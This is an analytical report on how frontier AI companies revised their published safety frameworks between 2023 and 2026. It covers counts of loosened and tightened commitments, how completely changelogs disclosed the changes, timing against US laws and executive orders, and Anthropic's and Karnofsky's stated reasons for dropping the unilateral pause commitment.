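Several companies besides Google DeepMind removed specific numbers from their policies. Anthropic dropped its rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a full assessment. Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, but replaced this with evaluations before and after launch. xAI replaced its maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on the MASK benchmark with general language about acceptable risk.

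The companies may have made these deletions because they feared legal exposure or because they discovered that the numbers were arbitrary. Zhu measured the direction of the changes but not their cause, which cannot be determined from the wording alone.

### What the companies told their readers

Companies published accounts of their changes for eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. The eight revisions contain 392 material changes, including additions. Readers could identify 140 of these (36%) from the companies' accounts. For another 134 (34%), they could learn only that something in a group of commitments had changed. The accounts omit the remaining 118 (30%). The share of unidentified changes is therefore 64% on the strict reading, which counts the 134 as unidentified, and 30% on the lenient reading.

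The rate depends partly on how finely one divides the text, because a single changelog line may cover several commitments. When Zhu counted sections instead, and treated a section as identified if the company had announced any change in it, the strict figure fell to 49% and the lenient one to 20%.

A long explanation can still say little about particular commitments. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words but does not identify 58 of the 86 changes on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic did explain why it had given up its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main reason was that the risk depends on what all developers do. But Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits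 to a separate compliance document.

Google DeepMind's list of changes in version 3.1, from April 2026, has only six items and 358 words, but it was the most complete of the eight accounts, covering 14 of the 27 changes. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the revision an overall improvement, and Zhu's counts of 10 tightenings, 11 additions and 6 loosenings are consistent with that. Google DeepMind's list included eight of the tightenings and none of the loosenings.

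Most of the other revisions show a milder version of this pattern. Across all eight revisions, 70% of loosenings are unidentified on the strict reading, compared with 52% of tightenings, and the share is higher for loosenings in seven of the eight. On the lenient reading, the shares are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies were about as likely to mention the area of a commitment they had loosened as of one they had tightened, but they were less likely to make clear how the commitment had changed when they had loosened it.

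Some of the omitted changes concern important promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In April 2025 it replaced this promise with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its own discretion, but did not include the change among the twelve items in its changelog. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", also without identifying the change. Meta, by contrast, listed the loosening of its rule on releasing high-risk models. Zhu does not infer a motive from this pattern, because changelog writers may simply prefer to mention additions.

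### What a redline adds

A redline shows every edit, including any the company does not mention. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline contains fifteen edits. Nine of them produce five material changes, of which four loosen the policy and one adds to it. On a strict reading, someone relying only on the version history and changelog that Anthropic published for this revision would have missed two of the five changes.

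Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a similar case a journalist found. Anthropic had promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it had a model at ASL-3, but later dropped the promise. The main version history on its website did not explicitly list the change, but a redline linked from the same page showed it.

Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether each one tightens or loosens the policy. Nothing Anthropic published shows the direction of two of the five changes in version 3.1. Zhu therefore proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

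Readers need the old versions to check a changelog. Anthropic's compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three. Companies also replaced nine policy files without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, which therefore no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

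### How reliable the coding is

A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of 45 from the rest, and changed one of the 45. The same model coded everything three more times without access to the earlier codes, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model coded the disputed entries again, which led Zhu to change 37 of them. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the rules and knew what the study was testing.

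These checks support the finding on direction more than the findings on disclosure. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance-level, and researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The two extra models scored 0.92 against Zhu's codes on whether a commitment had been strengthened, weakened or otherwise changed. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, mostly because they separated "announced" from "partially announced" differently.

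The gap between loosenings and tightenings depends on where that same line is drawn, so it is less certain than it looks from the 70% and 52%. The lenient figure is also sensitive to how changes are classified. It fell from 53% to 30% in the re-examination, when Zhu reclassified many changes as partially announced. The strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of loosenings from 77% to 75%.

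Models from one family may also interpret text in the same ways, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people would be. Claude coded the policies of Anthropic, the company that made it, with no obvious sign of leniency. In the final codes, 88% of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments are classed as loosenings, compared with 67% for the other companies.

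### Scoring the policies

Zhu's counts do not measure how strict a policy was to begin with. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the policy did not mention it, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". Anthropic's policy of May 2025 scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A policy that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers belong to SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its policy, which came third.

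Two companies revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were doing their study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. In version 3.0 of its policy, Google DeepMind replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". It had previously promised to update its safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough), but the new version said only that it "may" do so if it judged this necessary.

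Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered the companies' scores. In the same two revisions, Zhu counted 34 loosenings but also more than 30 tightenings and additions.

Stelling and colleagues also describe how xAI dropped specific capability thresholds from its policy. The draft contained the thresholds, but in July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them, and the final policy, published in August, omitted them. The company may have had other reasons, but the order of events is what one would expect if it dropped the thresholds because they had become hard to comply with.

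A third assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies on expert judgement. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to early June. They could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

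The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the panel includes several researchers and advocates who share its concerns. Mistral, which received an F overall, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. These leanings could well affect the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

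That comparison supports the finding more strongly for some companies than for others. Anthropic replaced an explicit promise to pause training, and Meta replaced an explicit promise to withhold release. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The changes that Zhu and Stelling and colleagues document at Google DeepMind are less direct. The company now allows itself to consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. This gives it more room to proceed but does not remove a promise to pause.

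The three assessments are not fully independent. Zhu used some of Stelling and colleagues' examples to calibrate the coding, and the Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Still, Anthropic ranks first in both sets of scores despite having the most loosenings in Zhu's data. Anthropic had promised more than most, so it had more to take back. A company with a vague policy has little to loosen, and the five developers that have never revised their policies cannot appear in the loosening figures. A high count of loosenings is therefore poor evidence that a company's policy is now weaker than its rivals'.

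All three assessments also document companies making their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Clauses like these are what the competition explanation predicts.

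## Setting the revisions against the dates of laws, vetoes and elections

The text of a revision rarely shows why a company made it, but its date can support or weaken some explanations. If companies are responding to the threat of regulation, for example, they should tighten their policies while a bill is gaining support and loosen them once it has passed or failed. There have been several chances to check this in the United States since 2023, including one prominent veto, two state laws on frontier AI and three federal attempts to override state laws.

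### The chronology

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. He did so through Order 14148, according to *House Document 119-28* (2025), a White House letter to Congress. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which directed agencies to undo measures they had adopted under Biden's order.

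If a model cost more than $100 million to train, California's SB 1047 would have required its developer to test it for the ability to cause critical harm and to put safeguards in place. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, according to *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), a statement from Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. The state Senate then approved it by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

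Between the veto and the new law, Congress considered a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. States that enforced such laws stood to lose federal broadband money. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. The Senate removed it early on 1 July 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported.

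Trump tried again with Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made some federal funding depend on compliance with a proposed national framework, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Eight days later, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act anyway (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the two states as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree on any.

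Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The month Hochul signed it, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as well short of a mandatory regime and weaker than an earlier draft. By late July, a voluntary system for reviewing models was close to final, though *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) questioned whether it was truly voluntary.

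The table lists these events alongside all nineteen revisions Zhu found. The last column shows how many of the changes to existing commitments Zhu counted as loosening them. A dash means Zhu has no count for that revision.

| Date | Political event | Policy change | Loosenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Order 14110 | | |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish policies by the Paris summit | | |
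| 28 August 2024 | California Assembly passes SB 1047 | | |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | | |
| 15 October 2024 | | Anthropic 2.0 | 47 of 57 |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election | | |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | | |
| 3–17 February 2025 | Paris summit (10–11 February) | First policies of seven companies | |
| 4 February 2025 | | Google DeepMind 2.0 | – |
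| 20 February 2025 | | xAI, second draft | 1 of 1 |
| 31 March 2025 | | Anthropic 2.1 | – |
| 15 April 2025 | | OpenAI 2 | 30 of 32 |
| 14 May 2025 | | Anthropic 2.2 | – |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws | | |
| 20 August 2025 | | xAI | 17 of 27 |
| 22 September 2025 | | Google DeepMind 3.0 | 17 of 23 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | | |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Order 14365 against state AI laws | | |
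| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | | |
| 30 December 2025 | | xAI | 1 of 4 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | | |
| February 2026 | | Microsoft | 9 of 13 |
| 24 February 2026 | | Anthropic 3.0 | 56 of 60 |
| March 2026 | White House urges Congress to override state AI laws | | |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the final RAISE Act | | |
| 2 April 2026 | | Anthropic 3.1 | 4 of 4 |
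| 7 April 2026 | | Meta 2 | 11 of 24 |
| 17 April 2026 | | Google DeepMind 3.1 | 6 of 16 |
| 29 April 2026 | | Anthropic 3.2 | – |
| 26 May 2026 | | Anthropic 3.3 | – |
| June 2026 | Trump signs the order on early access to models | | |
| 30 June 2026 | | xAI | 24 of 34 |
| 7 July 2026 | | Naver 2.0 | 11 of 15 |
| 8 July 2026 | | Anthropic 3.4 | – |
| 2 August 2026 | European Commission can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models | | |
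| 3 November 2026 | US midterm elections | | |

The latest revision in Zhu's collection dates from July 2026, so it cannot show how companies responded to European enforcement or to the midterms.

With this many events, a revision will often fall close to one by chance. Between 1 October 2024 and 31 May 2026, about 64% of days were within thirty days, before or after, of an American event with an exact date in the table. Of the sixteen revisions in that period, seven (44%) fell that close. Two others were one day outside that range, and Microsoft's, which Zhu dates only to the month, is counted as outside it. The revisions were therefore no more clustered around political events than randomly chosen days would be, and a short gap between an event and a revision is weak evidence that one led to the other.

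### The veto of SB 1047

Anthropic's first revision seems to fit the threat explanation best. Version 2.0 took effect sixteen days after the veto, and 47 of its 57 changes to existing commitments loosened them. One change replaced the company's general promise to pause.

The veto probably lowered regulatory pressure, but it did not remove the threat of a law. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not act. A company that expected a less demanding bill to follow therefore still had a reason to try to prevent it.

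Sixteen days is also very little time to write version 2.0. By Zhu's count, it contained 79 material changes, including additions, and Anthropic's board has to approve revisions. The company probably wrote most of the text while Newsom was still deciding, or before the legislature had voted. The threat explanation predicts tightening in that period. Anthropic could have held back a finished draft until the veto, or added the largest loosenings at the last minute, but nothing in the public record indicates that it did either.

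The policy's first anniversary, on 19 September 2024, explains the date of version 2.0 at least as well. Anthropic published that version with a review of its first year under the old rules. On the same day, it detailed its planned safeguards for ASL-3 models, including real-time conversation filters and limits on which employees can access the model weights (Anthropic, 2026). It called these descriptions "non-binding", so it disclosed more about its plans while committing itself to less.

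SB 1047 may also have given companies a reason to promise less while it was pending. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described it as codifying voluntary commitments the largest AI companies had already made. If legislators write laws this way, a company that promises more may face a stricter law. In the forestalling model, by contrast, voluntary restraint only weakens the demand for regulation.

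### The policies of February 2025

The largest wave of new commitments came just after federal pressure fell. Between 3 and 17 February 2025, two to four weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, seven companies published their first safety policies. Zhu counts 131 commitments in the first policies of Meta, Microsoft and xAI alone, but does not count them as tightenings because there were no earlier versions to compare them with.

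The Paris summit explains the timing much better than American politics does. Six of the seven companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their policies before the Paris summit, and all six had done so by the day it ended. The seventh, NVIDIA, was not one of the sixteen original signatories and published on 17 February. When the six made their promise, Biden's order was in force and SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature. So if regulatory pressure led to their policies, it was the pressure of about nine months earlier. Matching each policy with the politics of the month it came out would make it look as if companies commit themselves more when pressure falls.

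The cluster also counts against a simple version of the threat explanation, in which companies drop a voluntary promise as soon as a law becomes less likely. Most of the Seoul signatories published something even though they faced no legal penalty for missing the deadline. They may have worried about their reputations, or about governments other than the American one.

Falling pressure could still have made the policies weaker than they would otherwise have been. Stelling and colleagues later gave the policies low scores, and xAI loosened one commitment within ten days of publishing its first draft. But without drafts from 2024, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had planned to promise more.

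### Revisions as the state laws arrived

The defeat of the moratorium on 1 July 2025 raised regulatory pressure, because it left states free to legislate. Over the next three months, xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their policies, and both mostly loosened them. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 on 22 September, when SB 53 had passed the legislature and was awaiting Newsom's decision. Version 3.0 made 23 changes to existing commitments, and 17 of them loosened the policy.

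The date fits several explanations, so it is poor evidence for any one of them. Google DeepMind may have thought that SB 53 was certain to become law and that it had nothing left to forestall. It may have removed promises that would soon carry legal risk, such as the numerical example in its threshold for AI research. Or it may have given the bill little weight, since Newsom had vetoed the last one.

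Google DeepMind also appears to revise its policy on a fairly regular schedule, with gaps of roughly nine, eight and seven months between its four versions. Version 3.0 would have been due at about this time regardless of California politics.

The revision closest to a legal date is xAI's of 30 December 2025, published two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI renamed its policy, previously called a Risk Management Framework, with a title close to the statute's term, "frontier AI framework". The revision loosened only one existing commitment, tightened three and added five. The law probably determined when xAI published this version, and may have led it to promise more. Exactly six months later, with the law still in force, xAI revised the policy again, and 24 of the 34 changes to existing commitments loosened them.

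The spring of 2026 also fits the threat explanation poorly, but for a different reason. The White House was pressing Congress to override state laws, and companies that expected it to succeed would have had less reason to restrain themselves. Yet in April Meta and Google DeepMind both published revisions in which fewer than half of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. The companies may have doubted that Congress would act, because the Senate had rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. California's law was also already in force.

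Only three of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced in the main comparison tightened more existing commitments than they loosened: xAI's December 2025 revision, Meta's revision and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. All three came after Newsom signed SB 53, which may mean that a signed law encourages tightening more than the threat of one. However, four of the other revisions also came after the signing, and they mostly loosened existing commitments. If the three were randomly distributed among the twelve, there would be about a 16% chance that all of them came after the signing.

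### A rough test

Grouping the revisions by the direction of regulatory pressure gives a result that looks strong at first. This comparison reuses the paper's counts, but Zhu did not make it. The grouping assumes that three revisions came out under falling pressure: Anthropic 2.0 after the veto, OpenAI 2 after the revocation of Biden's order, and Anthropic 3.0 after Trump's order against state laws. The comparison group is the Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft revisions from August 2025 onwards, when state laws were advancing or in force. It leaves out Naver, which is South Korean, and xAI's single change of February 2025.

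| Revisions in the falling-pressure group | Loosenings in that group | Loosenings in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, Anthropic 3.0, OpenAI 2 | 133 of 149 (89%) | 85 of 141 (60%) |
| Anthropic 2.0, OpenAI 2 | 77 of 89 (87%) | 141 of 201 (70%) |
| Anthropic 2.0, OpenAI 2 and every revision after the order of 11 December 2025 | 184 of 240 (77%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Under the initial grouping, companies loosened their policies more often when pressure was falling (89% versus 60%). These figures leave out new commitments. Counting those as tightenings lowers the shares to 64% and 34%, but the gap stays about the same.

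The gap depends on which group Anthropic 3.0 belongs in. It came out almost eleven weeks after Trump's order, but also almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, so one could equally say that pressure had risen. Moving it from the falling-pressure group to the other group narrows the gap from 29 percentage points to 16. If it stays in the falling-pressure group because of Trump's order, the later revisions by Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI belong there too, and the gap narrows to nine points.

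A bigger problem is that no company appears in both groups under the initial grouping. All the falling-pressure revisions are by Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the oldest policies. The 89% may therefore reflect which companies revised their policies rather than when they did. The 290 individual changes make the comparison look much better supported than it is, because changes within a revision depend on each other, as do revisions by the same company. The comparison is effectively between six companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest shares of loosenings. The chance of picking that pair at random from the six is 1 in 15, so even this perfect separation would not meet the usual 1 in 20 threshold for statistical significance.

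Zhu split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and found that loosenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before that date and 72% after it. This small decline partly reflects Meta's arrival in the later group, a problem that comparing each company with itself avoids. Among the three companies with traced revisions both before and after the date, the share of loosenings rose from 82% to 93% at Anthropic and from 59% to 71% at xAI, but fell from 74% to 38% at Google DeepMind. If SB 53 influenced all three companies, it affected them differently.

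### Other things that changed at the same time

Companies take time to write and approve a policy, and presumably longer for a major rewrite, so they may publish it well after making the decision. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic internally released an update to its rules for employees who report breaches of its safety policy, but it did not post the update publicly until 24 March. In between, the White House campaign against state laws had reached Congress, and someone who knew only the public date might think Anthropic had been responding to it.

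Rival companies also released models around the same dates. On 20 January 2025, the day that Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. OpenAI's revision followed in April and included its clause about competitors with weaker safeguards. Competition explains that clause more directly than the revocation does, but the dates alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

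OpenAI had other reasons to revise its policy by then. It had labelled the December 2023 version a "beta", so a replacement was likely in any political climate. Under the new version, a model made by shrinking or fine-tuning another one will ordinarily need no additional safeguards if the original was below the "high" threshold. This saves work for a company that releases many variants of its models, regardless of which administration is in office.

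Old promises become harder to keep as models become more capable, and some revisions came just before a promise would have applied. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. On the same day, the House of Representatives passed the budget bill containing the moratorium on state AI laws. Falling regulatory pressure may therefore have contributed, but the approaching release explains a change to this particular standard more directly.

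Similarly, Anthropic published version 3.0 two weeks after it reported that it had become hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. That report came much closer to the revision than Trump's order of the previous December did, and it concerned a threshold in the policy itself.

Both revisions and political events became more frequent over the period. Ten of the nineteen revisions came between February and July 2026. Stronger models may have caused both trends by making legislators more worried and old policies harder to follow. In that case, revisions and laws would fall close together in time even if neither affected the other.

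### What a sound event study would need

An event study measures the effect of a piece of news by comparing what happened just after it with what would have been expected without it. Financial economists use the method on share prices, which respond within minutes. It suits safety policies far less well, because most companies revise them no more than twice a year, and companies can anticipate most laws.

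The news therefore has to be a surprise, or the researcher has to know how surprising it was. When the California Assembly passed SB 1047, companies knew that Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. If a company already thought a veto 80% likely, the veto removed only the remaining 20% chance that the bill would become law, and the company may have made most of its adjustment earlier. Forecasts from the time and the companies' own internal estimates would help to measure how surprising the veto was.

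The researcher would also have to decide in advance whether each event raised or lowered pressure, for which companies, and how long a response might take. A six-month window would capture slow responses, but within six months of almost any event in the table, another event changed the pressure in the opposite direction. Dated internal drafts would largely solve this problem by showing whether a company changed a clause before or after the news. Whoever codes the changes as tighter or looser should not know their dates.

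The best comparison available from public documents is probably between the promises in a company's policy that a bill covered and those it didn't, since the bill's failure should mainly affect the promises it covered. Suppose that 60% of changes to both kinds are normally loosenings, but that in the first revision after the bill fails, the share rises to 85% for the covered promises and 65% for the rest. The five-point rise among the rest would reflect competition, stronger models and anything else that affects the whole policy. Subtracting it from the 25-point rise among the covered promises would give an estimate of 20 points for the effect of the bill's failure.

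Zhu has released the coded commitments, so a researcher could try this by labelling each one according to whether SB 1047 or SB 53 covered it. The estimate would be wrong if competition put more pressure on the covered commitments than on the others. This is a real risk with frontier AI, because a commitment to withhold an unsafe model is both an obvious thing for a legislator to require and one of the hardest to keep while rivals are releasing their models.

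## The reasons companies give for their revisions

The date of a revision does not establish why a company made it, so the company's stated reasons matter too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, published on 24 February 2026, is the best case because the company published its reasons, the employee who led the rewrite published a much longer account, and several colleagues argued with critics in public. They agree that Anthropic was right to drop its promise to pause, though not all for the same reason.

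### What replaced the promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to halting training or withholding a model if the model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

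The two lists differ most for the most dangerous models. Suppose a model could significantly help a team with expert backing to make a biological weapon far more destructive than Covid-19. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong case that neither use nor theft of the model would significantly raise the likelihood of such an attack. This would probably require security that could keep out state-backed hackers. Anthropic's own plan for such a model is to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

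Anthropic now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, it set itself the goal of becoming at least as good at bypassing its own chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, based on Anthropic's own comparison and assessment.

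Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In it, Anthropic has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. If that argument depends heavily on the danger that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the report that outside researchers could not judge its conclusions. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review.

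Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a highly capable model. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

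Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic rewrote the policy with this situation in mind, though it acknowledged that it had not yet arisen. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds that the company may consider pausing in other cases, which leaves that decision entirely to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's three reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic argues that three problems together undermined the old policy: the evidence about thresholds was ambiguous, there was "an anti-regulatory political climate", and one company could hardly meet the requirements for more capable models on its own.

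Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it would be a clear event that the company could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. In biology, this did not happen. The company's models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

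Ambiguity alone is a weak argument for loosening a policy. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can apply the stricter safeguards until it knows, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 in May 2025. The argument works only if the next set of safeguards is much more expensive. Version 3.0 also removed one of the thresholds that had become hard to judge. As GovAI explains, the new version replaced the two thresholds for automated AI research with a single one at the higher level.

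Anthropic says that governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain much support at the federal level. It had hoped governments would be helping to coordinate safeguards by the time its models needed ones that no company could provide alone. Yet in the same announcement, it counts the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice among the policy's successes, because they require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic is therefore complaining that no government had required its competitors to adopt the more expensive safeguards.

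Anthropic argues that the requirements were too hard for one company to meet, citing the research organisation RAND, which judged SL5, its highest standard of security for model weights, "currently not possible". But according to GovAI, the next security level Anthropic had to meet corresponded to RAND's less demanding SL4. SL4 may also have been unachievable on Anthropic's schedule, but the RAND quotation does not establish that.

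The company says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change was mainly about "learning from design flaws and making improvements". He denies that it was prompted by high risk from current models or by a sudden realisation that sufficient regulation was unlikely, which he says he had known for some time.

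In his experience, the old policy worked well when it set a target that was difficult but achievable. Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons needed work from teams across the company, many of which had other priorities, and he believes the filters would not have become as robust without the policy. The security requirements prompted the company to invest more in security, but he worries that the emphasis on protecting model weights drew effort away from routine weaknesses.

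The requirements for the next levels seemed unachievable to Karnofsky. Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

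Karnofsky argues that the earlier policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. The company decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and finding that one had could have forced it to pause while its competitors continued. Karnofsky thought such a pause would do the public little good, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest under the new policy because an unwelcome finding no longer has such drastic consequences.

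This part of Karnofsky's account is fairly credible because it is awkward for Anthropic, giving readers a reason to doubt the company's earlier findings that its models had not crossed the higher thresholds. A later securities filing also fits his account. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, dated 10 November 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Under the old policy, a finding like this about a model could have forced the pause that Karnofsky feared. However, AI had also advanced since February, and a company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to disclose such a finding.

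Anthropic could have addressed the distortion by keeping the pause and letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky supports more outside review, but says that the practice is new and that suitably independent reviewers are hard to find. He also opposes a binding promise to pause, because he thinks that in the current political climate a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

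Anthropic may also have learned little of this from experience. Karnofsky says he already thought that protecting model weights from states would be unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting companies to "figure something out" if neither more time nor regulation came. He says he was surprised by how firmly people treated the policy as a binding promise, and that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had foreseen this.

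Karnofsky also says he began to push for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before Anthropic published it. Drake Thomas, another employee, recalls that many staff could see early discussions of something similar in January 2025. So the rewrite cannot have begun as a response to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. It did begin around the time Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, but Karnofsky also joined the company full-time that month, which explains the date just as well.

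### Escape clauses

Karnofsky argues that these policies were never meant to make careful companies stop while careless ones continued. He quotes METR's 2023 proposal, in which METR suggested a clause that would let a developer keep going if the risk from others was unacceptably high and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe. Karnofsky included a similar clause in his 2024 Carnegie primer on if-then commitments.

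He also writes that Anthropic's policy had "always" warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fits version 2.0 better than the original 2023 policy, which made an exception only for an extreme emergency. GovAI found that Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0, thirteen months later. Under that version, Anthropic "might lower" its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

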